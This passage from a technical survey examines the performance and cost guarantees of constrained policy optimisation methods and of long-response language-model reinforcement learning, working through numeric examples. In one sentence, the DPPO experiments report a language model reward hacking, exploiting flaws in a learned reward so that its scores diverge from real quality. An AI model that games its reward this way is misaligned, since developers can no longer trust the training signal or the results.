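Here ν is the weight on cost, T controls the size of the change, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. For the machine, with T = 1, the probability of "fast" rises from 0.1 to 0.158 if ν = 0 and falls to 0.074 if ν = 2. At ν = 1.22, reward and cost cancel and the policy stays the same.

The algorithm, FOCOPS, then trains a network to imitate π* on the recorded states, using only first-order gradients. This avoids CPO's Taylor approximations and conjugate gradient step. CPO's bound on how far cost can exceed the limit applies to π*, but the policy that runs is the network, and the theorem does not limit how much the imitation error adds to cost.

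The bound also holds only if T and ν solve a second optimisation problem, which takes too much computation for large state spaces. In practice, Zhang and colleagues choose a fixed T by trial and error. They raise ν when the measured cost return is above the limit and lower it otherwise, so FOCOPS corrects for measured cost in the same way as the Lagrangian methods. In tests on six simulated robots with speed limits, FOCOPS roughly met the limits, and on five of them it earned more reward than CPO and two Lagrangian methods.

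Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, also use two steps and first-order gradients, but they put the penalties back. Their algorithm, CUP, first maximises the reward surrogate minus a multiple of √D, where D is the average KL divergence from the old policy. It then projects onto the policies that satisfy

J_C(π) + cost surrogate + β√D ≤ d.

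Their theorem assumes exact solutions to both problems and says that the excess over d is at most proportional to β. This cannot be right for small β. At β = 0 it would guarantee the limit exactly, but the constraint would then be the same as CPO's, and the room example showed that a policy can pass CPO's test and still break the limit. Corollary 2 gives a correct version for ordinary advantages:

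J_C(π') ≤ d + (c − β)√D, with c = √2 · γε_C/(1−γ)².

A larger β therefore makes the update safer, and the limit holds exactly once β reaches c.

CUP's bounds also cover the advantage estimator that most implementations use, which blends recorded outcomes with learned values according to a parameter w. With this estimator, the penalty contains the factor γw(n−1) + 1, where n is the number of states. For γ = 0.99, w = 0.95 and 1,000 states, the penalty's coefficient is 47 times the one in Corollary 1. For robots with continuous states, the coefficient is infinite unless w = 0.

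In CUP's own experiments, with ten seeds on five simulated robot tasks, its average cost over the last 500 iterations was below the limit every time. It also had the highest return of the methods that met the limit. CPO exceeded the limit on three of the five tasks.

### A trust region that contains only safe policies

Constrained TRPO (C-TRPO), the method that Milosevic and colleagues propose in *Embedding Safety into RL*, removes the separate cost constraint and changes the definition of distance. It adds to the KL divergence a *barrier*, a term that grows without limit as a policy approaches the cost limit. Let m be the old policy's margin, d − J_C(π), and m' the new policy's. With the barrier function used in the experiments, x ln x, the new divergence is

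KL + β · [ m ln(m/m') − m + m' ].

The bracket is zero when the margins are equal and goes to infinity as m' goes to zero. For the machine with a limit of 0.95, it is 0.35 if the probability of "fast" rises to 0.2 and 1.45 at 0.23, and it grows without bound as the probability approaches 0.233, where the cost return reaches the limit. A trust region of any finite size therefore contains only safe policies. With δ = 0.01 and β = 1, the exact C-TRPO update raises the probability of "fast" to 0.121, compared with 0.146 for CPO. C-TRPO's increase is smaller because the barrier has some effect well below the limit, while CPO's constraint has none until the predicted cost reaches it.

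The safety claim is correct if costs are exact, because no update from a safe policy can then break the limit. But computing m' requires the cost return of a policy that has never been run. If that return were available, CPO could also constrain the true cost and would be equally safe.

A separate theorem covers infinitely small steps, where the policy follows a continuous path. With exact gradients and a parameterisation that can represent every policy, a path that starts in the safe set never leaves it, and the return converges to the best value that the cost limit allows. This is an advantage over methods that add a barrier to the objective, which generally converge to a slightly different policy. The theorem does not specify how small a finite step has to be.

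The algorithm that actually runs replaces the new policy's cost return with the surrogate's prediction. It also swaps the order of the policies in the divergence. If A is the predicted rise in cost, the bracket becomes

(m − A) ln( (m − A)/m ) + A.

At the cost limit, where A = m, this equals m, so the barrier is no longer infinite there. The definition excludes predictions beyond the limit, as CPO's constraint does. Once the margin is small compared with δ/β, the barrier hardly restricts the update.

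In the room example, the old policy enters the room with probability 0.1 and acts riskily inside with probability 0.1, so its expected cost is 0.01. Suppose the limit is 0.015, δ = 0.01, β = 1 and the reward favours raising both probabilities equally. They can rise to just under 0.125, where the predicted cost is just under 0.015 and the full divergence is only 0.007. But the true cost is 0.0156, about 4% over the limit.

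A logarithmic barrier, −ln x, stays infinite at the cost limit even when it is computed from predicted costs. With the same settings, it would let the predicted cost use up at most 13% of the margin in one update. Milosevic and colleagues chose x ln x because it performed better. Neither barrier shows when the predicted cost is too low.

The remaining bound is like CPO's, with δ reduced by the amount the barrier uses. In the room example, the barrier uses half of δ at the limit, which lowers the penalty by 29%. An update with a predicted cost change of zero has a barrier term of zero for any β, so it can use all of δ for KL divergence and keeps CPO's full penalty. Milosevic and colleagues' further claim, that the bound eventually rules out any rise in cost as β grows, therefore does not follow.

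### C-TRPO compared with the other methods

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. Each method trained for 10 million steps with five seeds. They measured the final return and cost, and they also measured violations during training by adding up how far each policy's cost exceeded the limit. The table gives interquartile means over the seeds.

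| Task | Return, C-TRPO | Return, CPO | Final cost, C-TRPO | Final cost, CPO | Total violation, C-TRPO | Total violation, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 3,099 | 3,107 | 18.8 | 25.1 | 244 | 1,324 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 2,834 | 2,824 | 20.0 | 23.1 | 105 | 1,142 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 5,513 | 5,570 | 12.2 | 16.2 | 186 | 117 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 1,669 | 1,696 | 20.4 | 25.7 | 1,056 | 3,568 |
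| Car, buttons | 1.0 | 1.1 | 36.8 | 33.5 | 6,300 | 6,067 |
| Point, goals | 20.9 | 20.4 | 29.6 | 28.2 | 2,460 | 2,532 |
| Racecar, circle | 30.3 | 29.8 | 21.7 | 23.1 | 1,466 | 2,247 |
| Point, pushing | 0.9 | 0.7 | 27.1 | 28.9 | 2,626 | 2,701 |

C-TRPO earned about as much reward as CPO and cut violations by 70% to 91% on three of the speed-limit tasks and by 35% on the racecar task. On the other four tasks, it did about as well as CPO or worse. Its total violation was above zero on every task, so the practical algorithm was not safe throughout training. Some of the violations may come from initial policies that were already unsafe, which the theory does not cover.

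PCPO had fewer violations than CPO on five tasks, but its return was less than half of CPO's on HalfCheetah and about a quarter of CPO's on the racecar, unlike the higher rewards in its original tests. FOCOPS had more violations than CPO on seven tasks, and CUP had more on all eight, although CUP met every limit in its own paper. The CUP paper's results were averages from late in training, and a method that adjusts its cost weight from measured violations can exceed the limit many times before ending up near it.

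The penalty method P3O, which uses a fixed cost weight, had fewer violations than C-TRPO on six tasks. It matched C-TRPO's reward on the speed-limit tasks but earned very little on two of the navigation tasks.

Part of C-TRPO's advantage comes from its recovery rule. After a violation, it updates the policy only to reduce cost, until the cost return is below 80% of the limit. Milosevic and colleagues tested CPO with this rule and C-TRPO without it. C-TRPO still had fewer violations, so the barrier helps too. On the Ant task, violations increased as they added more noise to the cost estimates.

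The same group followed C-TRPO in 2025 with Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization, which applies the idea to PPO.

### When the average hides disasters

All of these methods limit the expected cost. Suppose one policy has a cost of 5 in every run, while another has a cost of 0 in 99% of runs and 500 in the other 1%. Both have an expected cost of 5, so both satisfy a limit of 5. If a cost of 500 means that the robot is destroyed, the second policy destroys about ten robots in 1,000 runs.

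Rare disasters are also hard to detect from data. A batch of 30 runs of the second policy has a 74% chance of containing no disaster, in which case the estimated cost return is zero. An algorithm that relies on this estimate would calculate that the policy could take more risk without exceeding the cost limit.

### The largest cost in a run

Some limits have to hold at every step, such as the distance a car keeps from pedestrians. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) handles such limits by bounding the expected largest cost in a run. The method adds the largest cost so far to the state and counts only increases in that maximum. A run with costs of 2, 5 and 3 then has increments of 2, 3 and 0, which add up to the maximum of 5. Since the maximum is now a sum over steps, the performance difference identity and the surrogate apply to it.

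The sum cannot be discounted, so the theory needs episodes of a fixed length. For N steps with an average TV distance v, the bound is

new expected maximum ≤ old expected maximum + surrogate + 2N²ε_D · v,

where ε_D is the worst-state advantage for the increments. At 1,000 steps, the factor in front of ε_D · v is two million.

The SCPO algorithm includes a penalty in its constraint, and Zhao and colleagues claim in Proposition 1 that each new policy therefore meets the limit on the expected maximum. The proof has a gap. It uses Jensen's inequality to convert TV distance to KL divergence, but the inequality applies to averages, and the proof's state weights are a sum over all N steps. For this argument to work, the penalty would need to be √N times larger, or about 32 times for 1,000 steps.

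Limiting the expected maximum does not exclude rare disasters either. If the cost of 500 in the earlier example occurs in a single step, the expected maximum is also 5. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only in expectation. A limit of zero would exclude such disasters, because a maximum that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero with probability one. But with that limit, the certified update can accept a policy with a positive penalty only if the surrogate predicts a negative maximum, and the true maximum is never negative.

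Zhao and colleagues set the limit to zero in their experiments, which used five simulated robots and 14 combinations of robots and obstacles. In the six results they highlight, SCPO's cost came close to zero once the policy converged. CPO, PCPO, a Lagrangian method and methods that correct individual actions did not achieve near-zero cost.

### The probability of a costly run

Another option is to constrain *value at risk* by limiting the probability that a run's cost reaches a threshold d. For example, a user might allow a cost of 100 or more in at most 5% of runs. The policy with rare disasters meets this requirement, since only 1% of its runs cost that much. It would do so even if each disaster cost 5 million, because value at risk doesn't depend on how far a cost exceeds the threshold. *Conditional* value at risk is the average cost of the worst 5% of runs. It is 100 for this policy and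 would rise if the disasters cost more.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization*, enforce the limit through Cantelli's inequality, which appeared with the cost bounds above. With μ and σ² again the mean and variance of a run's cost, and q the allowed probability, it is enough to have

(1/q − 1)σ² ≤ (d − μ)².

This condition is conservative because it has to hold for every distribution with the same mean and variance. The policy with rare disasters has μ = 5 and σ² = 2,475, so the inequality gives an upper bound of 21.5% on the probability of reaching 100, while the actual probability is 1%. At q = 5%, the policy would pass only if the threshold were about 222 or more. Unlike value at risk itself, the condition responds to the size of a disaster, because a larger one raises the variance.

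The method adds the accumulated cost y to the state so that it can write the squared total cost as a sum over steps. Each new cost c raises the squared total by c² + 2yc. For example, a cost of 3 followed by a cost of 2 adds 9 and then 4 + 12, which gives 25. The policy can also use y to behave more carefully after high early costs.

The worst-case theorem bounds how far the left side of the condition can exceed the right after an update. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01, ε_C = 0.1, μ = 5, d = 100 and q = 5%, one of the theorem's two terms alone allows an excess of 84,000. If the mean stays at 5, the variance can then rise from 475 to about 4,900, and the guaranteed ceiling on the probability rises from 5% to 35%.

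The inequality applies only if the mean is below the threshold. Otherwise, the algorithm switches to CPO's constraint on the mean until the policy recovers. Tangri and Calliess report no violations during training in environments where the constraint is feasible. They tested the algorithm on a simulated ant with a limited battery and a grid of icy tiles.

### When the deployed environment is different

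The guarantees so far assume that the policy runs in the environment that produced the data. Suppose "fast" breaks the machine half the time in a simulator but 70% of the time in the factory. The policy that goes fast with probability 0.2 has a simulated cost return of 0.826, which meets a limit of 0.95. In the factory its cost return is 1.119, 18% over the limit, even though the simulated value is exact.

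The cancellation argument behind the performance difference identity also gives a bound for this case. Let z be the largest TV distance, in any state, between the next-state probabilities of the two environments under the new policy. The two cost returns then differ by at most

γz/(1−γ) · (range of the simulated cost values).

For the machine, z is 0.04 and the values in the two states differ by 0.917, so the bound is 0.330, while the true difference is 0.293. Adding the bound to a certified ceiling for the simulator gives a certified ceiling for the factory.

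The user has to know z, and simulated data contain no information about it. Real data can provide an estimate for the states they cover. A robust method instead assumes a set of possible environments and requires the policy to meet the limit in all of them, so its guarantee covers only the environments in that set.

Long horizons weaken this bound too. If each step's cost is between 0 and 1 and nothing else is known about the cost values, their range can be as large as 1/(1−γ), and the bound becomes γz/(1−γ)². At γ = 0.99, if the simulator's next-state probabilities are off by 0.01, the bound allows an error of up to 99 in a cost return that can be at most 100.

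## Bounds for training language models on long responses

Long horizons are normal for language models, because the answer to one prompt can run to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers now use reinforcement learning, usually PPO or a close variant, to train these models on mathematics, programming and conversation. The theory still applies if we treat each token as an action and the prompt plus the text so far as the state. The model receives the reward R only when the response is complete, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. There is no discount, because whether the answer is right may depend on the last token. J(π) is then the expected reward of a response.

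In the running example, a repaired machine is back in its old state after one step, but two responses that differ in one token remain in different states until they end. The ergodicity coefficient of Dai and Gluzman, which tightened the bound for systems that recover quickly, therefore does not help with text. Rewards can differ less than states, since two differently worded solutions can both be correct, but a bound based on the shift in states does not account for this.

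### Two copies of the same model

Here π is the policy that generated the responses and π' is the one in training. The two differ even when their parameters are equal, because large training systems generate responses with a fast inference engine, then use a separate training engine to recompute the responses' probabilities and calculate the gradients.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trace the mismatch partly to rounding. The engines add the same numbers in different orders and at different precisions, so their results differ slightly. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and a tiny difference can change which ones it selects. A token with probability 0.9 in one engine may then have probability 0.001 in the other. The copy that generates responses can also be several gradient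 steps behind the copy being trained.

This mismatch weakens the argument that maximising the bound cannot make the policy worse. The training engine may be unable to reproduce the old policy with any parameters, and the penalty can then be above zero for every candidate. The bound also applies to the new policy as the training engine computes it, but users receive responses from an inference engine.

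Compression can make the gap at deployment much larger. In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed 20% of the channels in an agent's feed-forward layers, and its performance on a simulated shopping task nearly collapsed. They extend TRPO's discounted bound to policies under such perturbations. The extended bound keeps the penalty for the policy change and adds a margin for how much the improvement varies between perturbations.

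### An exact formula and two bounds

For each token of a response, let u_t be the ratio π'(y_t|s_t)/π(y_t|s_t). The probability of the whole response changes by the product of these ratios, so

J(π') − J(π) = E[ R · (u₁u₂⋯u_T − 1) ],

where the average is over responses from π and T is the length. Qi and colleagues expand the product token by token:

u₁u₂⋯u_T − 1 = Σₜ (u_t − 1) · u_{t+1}⋯u_T.

Setting the later ratios to 1 gives the surrogate, L = E[ R · Σₜ (u_t − 1) ]. The exact change is then

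J(π') − J(π) = L − E[ R · Σₜ (u_t − 1)(1 − u_{t+1}⋯u_T) ].

Every term in the remainder combines a change at one token with a change at a later token. Suppose a response has two tokens and receives a reward of 1 if both are right and 0 otherwise. An update raises the probability of the right token from 0.5 to 0.6 at each position, whatever came before. The expected reward rises from 0.25 to 0.36, an increase of 0.11. The surrogate predicts an increase of 0.25 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.10, so the remainder is 0.01.

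To bound the remainder, let TV_max be the largest TV distance in any state, and let S be the sum of the TV distances along a response, averaged over the old policy's responses. If the two policies share their random numbers, S is the expected number of tokens in an old response at which the new policy would choose differently. For rewards between −1 and 1, Qi and colleagues prove that

J(π') − J(π) ≥ L − 2T(T−1) · TV_max² and J(π') − J(π) ≥ L − 4S.

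Both proofs use the fact that the average of |u_t − 1| is twice the TV distance at token t. The average size of the other factor is twice the TV distance between the two policies' distributions over the rest of the response. The quadratic bound limits that distance to TV_max times the number of remaining tokens. The linear bound uses only the fact that no TV distance exceeds 1. In the two-token example, the quadratic penalty is 0.04 and the linear penalty is 0.8, so the quadratic bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.06, while the linear bound allows a loss of up to 0.7.

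At 4,096 tokens, both bounds are useful only for very small policy changes. The quadratic penalty is below 1 only if TV_max is under 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. The linear penalty is below 1 only if the average TV distance per token is under about 6 × 10⁻⁵, which means at most one token disagreement in every four responses.

Qi and colleagues describe the linear form as tighter for long responses. If every token has the same TV distance, however, it is tighter only when both penalties exceed 8. Neither bound is informative at that point, because reward can change by at most 2. The linear form is more useful when a few tokens account for most of the divergence, as they do when a mixture-of-experts model switches subnetworks.

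The linear bound also cannot guarantee an improvement, however small the update. The surrogate L is at most 2S, so L − 4S is at most −2S. A simpler argument gives a lower bound of −2S without the surrogate, because the two policies produce the same response with probability at least 1 − S, and a different response can lower the reward by at most 2. The linear bound therefore only limits how far the reward can fall, and it is never tighter than the simpler bound. The quadratic bound can guarantee an improvement, but at 4,096 tokens it can do so only if TV_max is below 1/4,095.

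### Probability ratios and probability mass

Qi and colleagues use this theory to criticise PPO's clipping. PPO tests whether the sampled token's ratio u_t has left an interval such as 0.8 to 1.2. Since |u_t − 1| equals twice the TV distance only on average, a single token gives a noisy estimate that depends heavily on how probable the token was.

Suppose an update raises a rare token's probability from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻². The ratio is 100, so PPO clips it, although the update has moved only about 0.01 of the probability. An update that lowers a common token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19 times as much, but PPO does not clip it because the ratio is 0.808. The first case comes up often because most tokens in a language model's large vocabulary are improbable.

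The comparison is correct for a single token, but small shifts add up over a whole response. A shift of 0.01 at each of 4,096 tokens gives S = 41. Measuring probability mass instead of ratios therefore removes a distortion, but the permitted changes are still too large for the bounds.

Their alternative, *Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization* (DPPO), drops a token's gradient if the divergence at that token exceeds a threshold and the gradient would push the ratio further from 1. Storing the full distribution over the vocabulary takes too much memory, so DPPO usually reduces it to two outcomes, the token in the data and all other tokens combined. The TV distance is then |π'(y_t|s_t) − π(y_t|s_t)|. A more detailed version tracks the 20 most probable tokens, which covered 99.4% of the probability at the start of one run and 99.9% after 100 steps. Both versions give lower bounds on the true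 divergence, but a guarantee would need an upper bound.

In most of the large experiments, the TV threshold was 0.2 and responses could be up to 16,384 tokens long. If TV_max were 0.2, the quadratic penalty at that length would be about 21 million. Like clipping, DPPO's rule does not enforce its threshold. The theory explains the choice of what to measure, but only experiments can show whether that choice helps.

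### Experiments with DPPO

To test stability, Qi and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least sometimes, so a stable algorithm should approach 100% accuracy on them. Two methods without a trust region collapsed as the mismatch between the engines grew, despite very low learning rates. DPPO kept the mismatch low and reached nearly perfect reward.

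The choice of old policy also mattered. Many open-source systems measure the policy change against probabilities recomputed by the training engine, rather than those from the engine that generated the text. Training collapsed for a PPO variant that did this, and for DPPO when it was modified to do the same. This agrees with the theory, in which π is the policy that generated the data.

Qi and colleagues looked for the cause of the collapses by starting from an unstable method and blocking as few updates as possible. Blocking only the updates on low-reward responses that had lowered a token's probability by 0.5 or more prevented collapse, but raising the threshold to 0.8 did not. At most 0.5% of updates were harmful in this way, so a few very large shifts in probability caused most of the instability.

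Clipping also slowed learning. When Qi and colleagues stopped clipping tokens with probabilities below 0.1, a model with 1.7 billion parameters learned considerably faster. The tokens that PPO-style training clipped most often included numbers, mathematical symbols and words that help structure an argument, such as "Wait" and "Since".

The larger tests used five training configurations, with models of 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, and measured scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions. The main baseline was GRPO, a variant of PPO that replaces the learned value function with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. DPPO learned faster than GRPO and reached higher final scores in all five configurations. Training collapsed in one configuration with GRPO and in another with a method that had no trust region.

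Qi and colleagues also trained a model with 4 billion parameters on a learned reward that imitates human preferences. By step 150, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended answers, had risen from 59.4% to 77.1% with GRPO and 80.9% with DPPO. The learned reward kept rising, from 51 to 70 for DPPO by step 450, but checkpoints after step 150 did worse on AlpacaEval. Qi and colleagues attribute the decline to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the learned reward. Even a tight bound on J would not have prevented it, because J was still rising.

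### Tighter bounds on the surrogate's error

Li, Liu and colleagues tighten the quadratic bound by estimating the shift in states more carefully. They assume rewards between 0 and 1. At token t, the surrogate's error is at most

2 · (largest expected advantage) · (TV distance between the two policies' distributions over the text so far).

The largest expected advantage is at most 2·TV_max. The classical argument adds up the possible disagreement at each earlier token, so the distributions of text before token t can differ by at most (t−1)·TV_max. Multiplying these two bounds, doubling the product, and summing over tokens gives 2T(T−1)·TV_max² again.

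KL divergence permits a smaller estimate because it adds up exactly along a text. If no token's KL divergence exceeds KL_max, the text before token t has a KL divergence of at most (t−1)·KL_max. Pinsker's inequality then limits the TV distance to √((t−1)·KL_max/2), which grows with the square root of the length. Summing over tokens gives a total error of at most

(4/3) · T^1.5 · KL_max.

Another estimate uses the fact that the two policies' distributions over the first part of a response cannot diverge more than their distributions over the complete response. Let KL_seq and TV_seq be the divergences between the distributions over complete responses. The error is at most 2T·√(KL_max · KL_seq), and also at most 4T·TV_max·TV_seq. Li, Liu and colleagues call these the mixed bounds.

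The table gives their figures for 4,096 tokens with KL_max = 10⁻⁴ and KL_seq = 0.01. The last column also assumes that TV_max = 0.005 and TV_seq = 0.05, which are both smaller than the upper bounds Pinsker's inequality gives for these KL values.

| Limit on the shift in the text so far | Growth with length | Error bound from KL | Error bound from KL and TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements add up (classical) | T² | 1,677 | 839 |
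| The same, but never above 1 | T, once the limit applies | 113.8 | 79.9 |
| Square root of accumulated KL | T^1.5 | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| Divergence of the whole response | T | 8.2 | 4.1 |

The best new bound is about 400 times smaller than the classical 1,677. The resulting guarantee is still vacuous at these settings, although Li and colleagues call it non-vacuous. Certifying an improvement would require the surrogate to predict a gain of more than 4.1, when the reward is at most 1. The assumed TV_seq of 0.05 already limits the change in reward to 0.05, without any surrogate.

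The new bounds are informative for a wider range of updates. When only KL_max is known, the classical bound falls below 1 if KL_max is below 6 × 10⁻⁸, and the square-root bound does so if KL_max is below 2.9 × 10⁻⁶. The second limit is 48 times larger but still far below the thresholds in use.

### Whether average divergence is enough

Li and colleagues write that controlling only the average divergence is provably insufficient, which seems to contradict the linear bound of Qi and colleagues. The proof by Li and colleagues uses a piece of text that the old policy generates with probability p. The next-token KL divergence is 1 after that text and 0 everywhere else. As p approaches 0, so does the average, but the maximum stays at 1, so no function of the average can bound the maximum.

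The proof is correct, but it does not show that the average fails to bound the change in *reward*. In the same example, the two policies behave differently in only a fraction p of responses, so the reward changes by at most p. The same paper's adaptive bound multiplies the average TV distance at each token by a limit on how far the rest of the response can diverge. Setting that limit to 1 gives the linear bound exactly.

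The average is therefore enough to limit harm but not to guarantee a gain. Suppose the old policy almost always begins a response with A, rarely begins with B, and answers correctly either way. The new policy begins with B in a fraction v of responses and always gets those wrong. The surrogate predicts almost no change because the old policy did well after B, but the reward falls by about v. S is also about v, so any valid penalty based on S alone must be at least S. For rewards between 0 and 1, the surrogate is never larger than S, so subtracting the penalty from it cannot leave a positive guaranteed gain. Guaranteeing a gain requires some limit on the divergence in text that the old policy rarely writes. The ε in the earlier bounds caused the same difficulty.

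### What masking a response can certify

*Trust region masking* removes a whole response from the update if the KL divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. The system can compute this divergence over the full vocabulary if it has stored the inference engine's outputs.

Li and colleagues prefer this to clipping because PPO does not clip a token with a very large ratio if its advantage is negative. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.9 because the engines compute it differently, the ratio is 900 and the gradient is huge. (The paper's example reverses these probabilities, which gives a ratio of 1/900 under its definition.) Removing only that token would prevent the huge gradient but leave the two policies as far apart as before.

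The same objection applies to removing the response. The theorem requires the KL limit to hold in every state the policies can reach, so if the mask removes anything, the limit has been exceeded and the bound no longer applies. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that masking can show the assumption is false and can protect the gradient from extreme ratios, but cannot restore the guarantee.

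Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. If 1,000 independent responses all pass, the user can be 95% confident that the mask would reject fewer than 0.3% of the old policy's responses. This bound does not cover text that only the new policy is likely to write.

Li and colleagues also offer a guarantee without the assumption about every state:

J(π') − J(π) ≥ L_kept − B − r − TV_seq.

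L_kept is the surrogate over the accepted responses, B bounds its error, and r is the share of responses that the mask rejects. The guarantee in this form can never be used to show an improvement, because the reward from accepted responses can rise by at most TV_seq. L_kept − B therefore cannot exceed TV_seq, and the right-hand side is never above −r.

The proof, however, supports a stronger result. Rejected responses contributed at most r to the expected reward under the old policy, so they cannot lower it by more than r, and the TV_seq term is unnecessary. Without that term, certification is possible in principle, but B remains an obstacle because it grows exponentially with length if the mask limits each token's ratio. Keeping B below 0.1 at 4,096 tokens requires every token's probability in an accepted response to stay within about 0.01% of its old value. Li and colleagues recommend an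 acceptance rate above 70% as a check on the assumption, but at 70% the r term alone allows a loss of 0.3.

Masking also favours short responses. If each token has a 10⁻⁴ probability of exceeding the threshold, 66% of 4,096-token responses pass, but only 19% of 16,384-token responses do. Li and colleagues propose variants that reduce this bias by averaging the deviation over the response.

They tested masking on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems and evaluated on the 2025 AIME. PPO's clipping increased the mismatch between the engines and lowered the score, compared with reweighting tokens without clipping. Training stayed stable with masking at either a maximum KL divergence of 0.05 or an average of 0.001 per token. The looser limits of 0.1 and 0.002 each failed when used alone but worked when combined.

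A maximum of 0.05 is 500 times the value in the paper's numerical illustration. For a response of 4,096 tokens, this maximum gives a square-root bound of about 2,600 on an error in a reward between 0 and 1. The experiments show that masking can stabilise training, but with a bound this large they do not test the guarantee.

### Other bounds from 2026

Several later papers return to the discounted bound. One of them, *Fibration Policy Optimization* (Li, Tsu and colleagues, 2026), proves that TRPO's guaranteed trust region shrinks to the old policy alone when γ = 1, and treats the region's size as a setting to tune. The shrinkage comes from the discounted formula. For responses of length at most T, the quadratic bound still allows policy changes with a TV distance of order 1/T.

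*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends the discounted bound to a broad family of divergences. It converts each divergence back to TV distance, so the new bounds cannot be tighter than the TV version. They also keep the factor 1/(1−γ)² and the maximum over states. The paper's best algorithm scored up to 50% higher than GRPO on mathematics and 14% higher on coding, but a tighter guarantee cannot explain these gains.

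*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole response as one action. The prompt is then the only state, and the policy does not influence which prompts arrive, so the bound has no term for a shift in states. The bound still subtracts a KL penalty, although importance sampling with exact averages does not need one.

The difficulty is again the variance of the weights. If each of 4,096 tokens has a ratio of 1.001, the ratio for the whole response is their product, about 60. The algorithm avoids such large ratios by using the geometric mean of the token ratios instead, but the bound does not cover this mean. At the upper clip limit of 1.005 on the mean, the probability of a 1,000-token response can grow by a factor of about 147. The limit is widest for prompts with only one correct response in the group. Varying the limit in this way raised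 a small reasoning model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME to 44.0%, compared with 41.3% for a fixed limit.

Wang and colleagues use an intermediate unit, treating each turn of an agent as one action. Having fewer actions reduces the penalty's length factor, but the TV distance per action can grow by a factor of up to the number of tokens in the action. If an agent writes 4,096 tokens in 32 equal turns, the worst-case quadratic penalty is only 3% lower than when each token is an action.

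*Beyond Importance Sampling* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the probability ratio with a smooth weight between 0 and 1, and claims an approximate improvement guarantee similar to TRPO's. In a preference-training test with three seeds, the method achieved 14.8% more reward than PPO and kept the trained model closer to the original.

### A bound on the cost of responses

A developer may also want to limit a cost, such as the share of responses that a classifier judges harmful. Qi and colleagues state their theorem for reward, but like the earlier bounds it carries over to cost with a change of sign. If the cost lies between 0 and 1 and L_C is its surrogate,

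J_C(π') ≤ J_C(π) + L_C + 2T(T−1) · TV_max².

The shared-randomness argument also gives J_C(π') ≤ J_C(π) + S, which doesn't depend on any worst-case quantity. Suppose 1% of the old policy's responses are harmful, the limit is 2%, and responses have 500 tokens. The bound then guarantees that the new policy meets the limit if S is at most 0.01, which is an average TV distance of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per token.

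For rare harms, KL divergence gives a better ceiling. Classifying responses as harmful or harmless cannot increase the KL divergence between the two policies. If p is the old share of harmful responses and q the new one, then

p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)) ≤ KL_seq.

With p = 1% and KL_seq = 0.01, q is at most 3.1%, while Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of 8.1%. Responses from the old policy are enough to estimate KL_seq, because it is an average over them. But the bound is informative only for small updates. If the KL divergence averages 0.001 per token, the looser kind of limit in the masking experiments, KL_seq is 4.1 at 4,096 tokens and the bound on q is 98%.

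Unlike an engineer testing a robot arm, a language model developer can often test a new policy before anyone is exposed to it. A harmful answer to a test prompt does no damage if nobody acts on it. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 60,000 independent responses are enough to show with 95% confidence that the harmful share is at most half a percentage point above the measured one. This test doesn't require limiting how much the policy changes, but its result applies only to the kind of prompts tested and to harm as the classifier measures it. The test is less suitable for agents that send messages or change files on real systems, because a trial run can itself cause harm.
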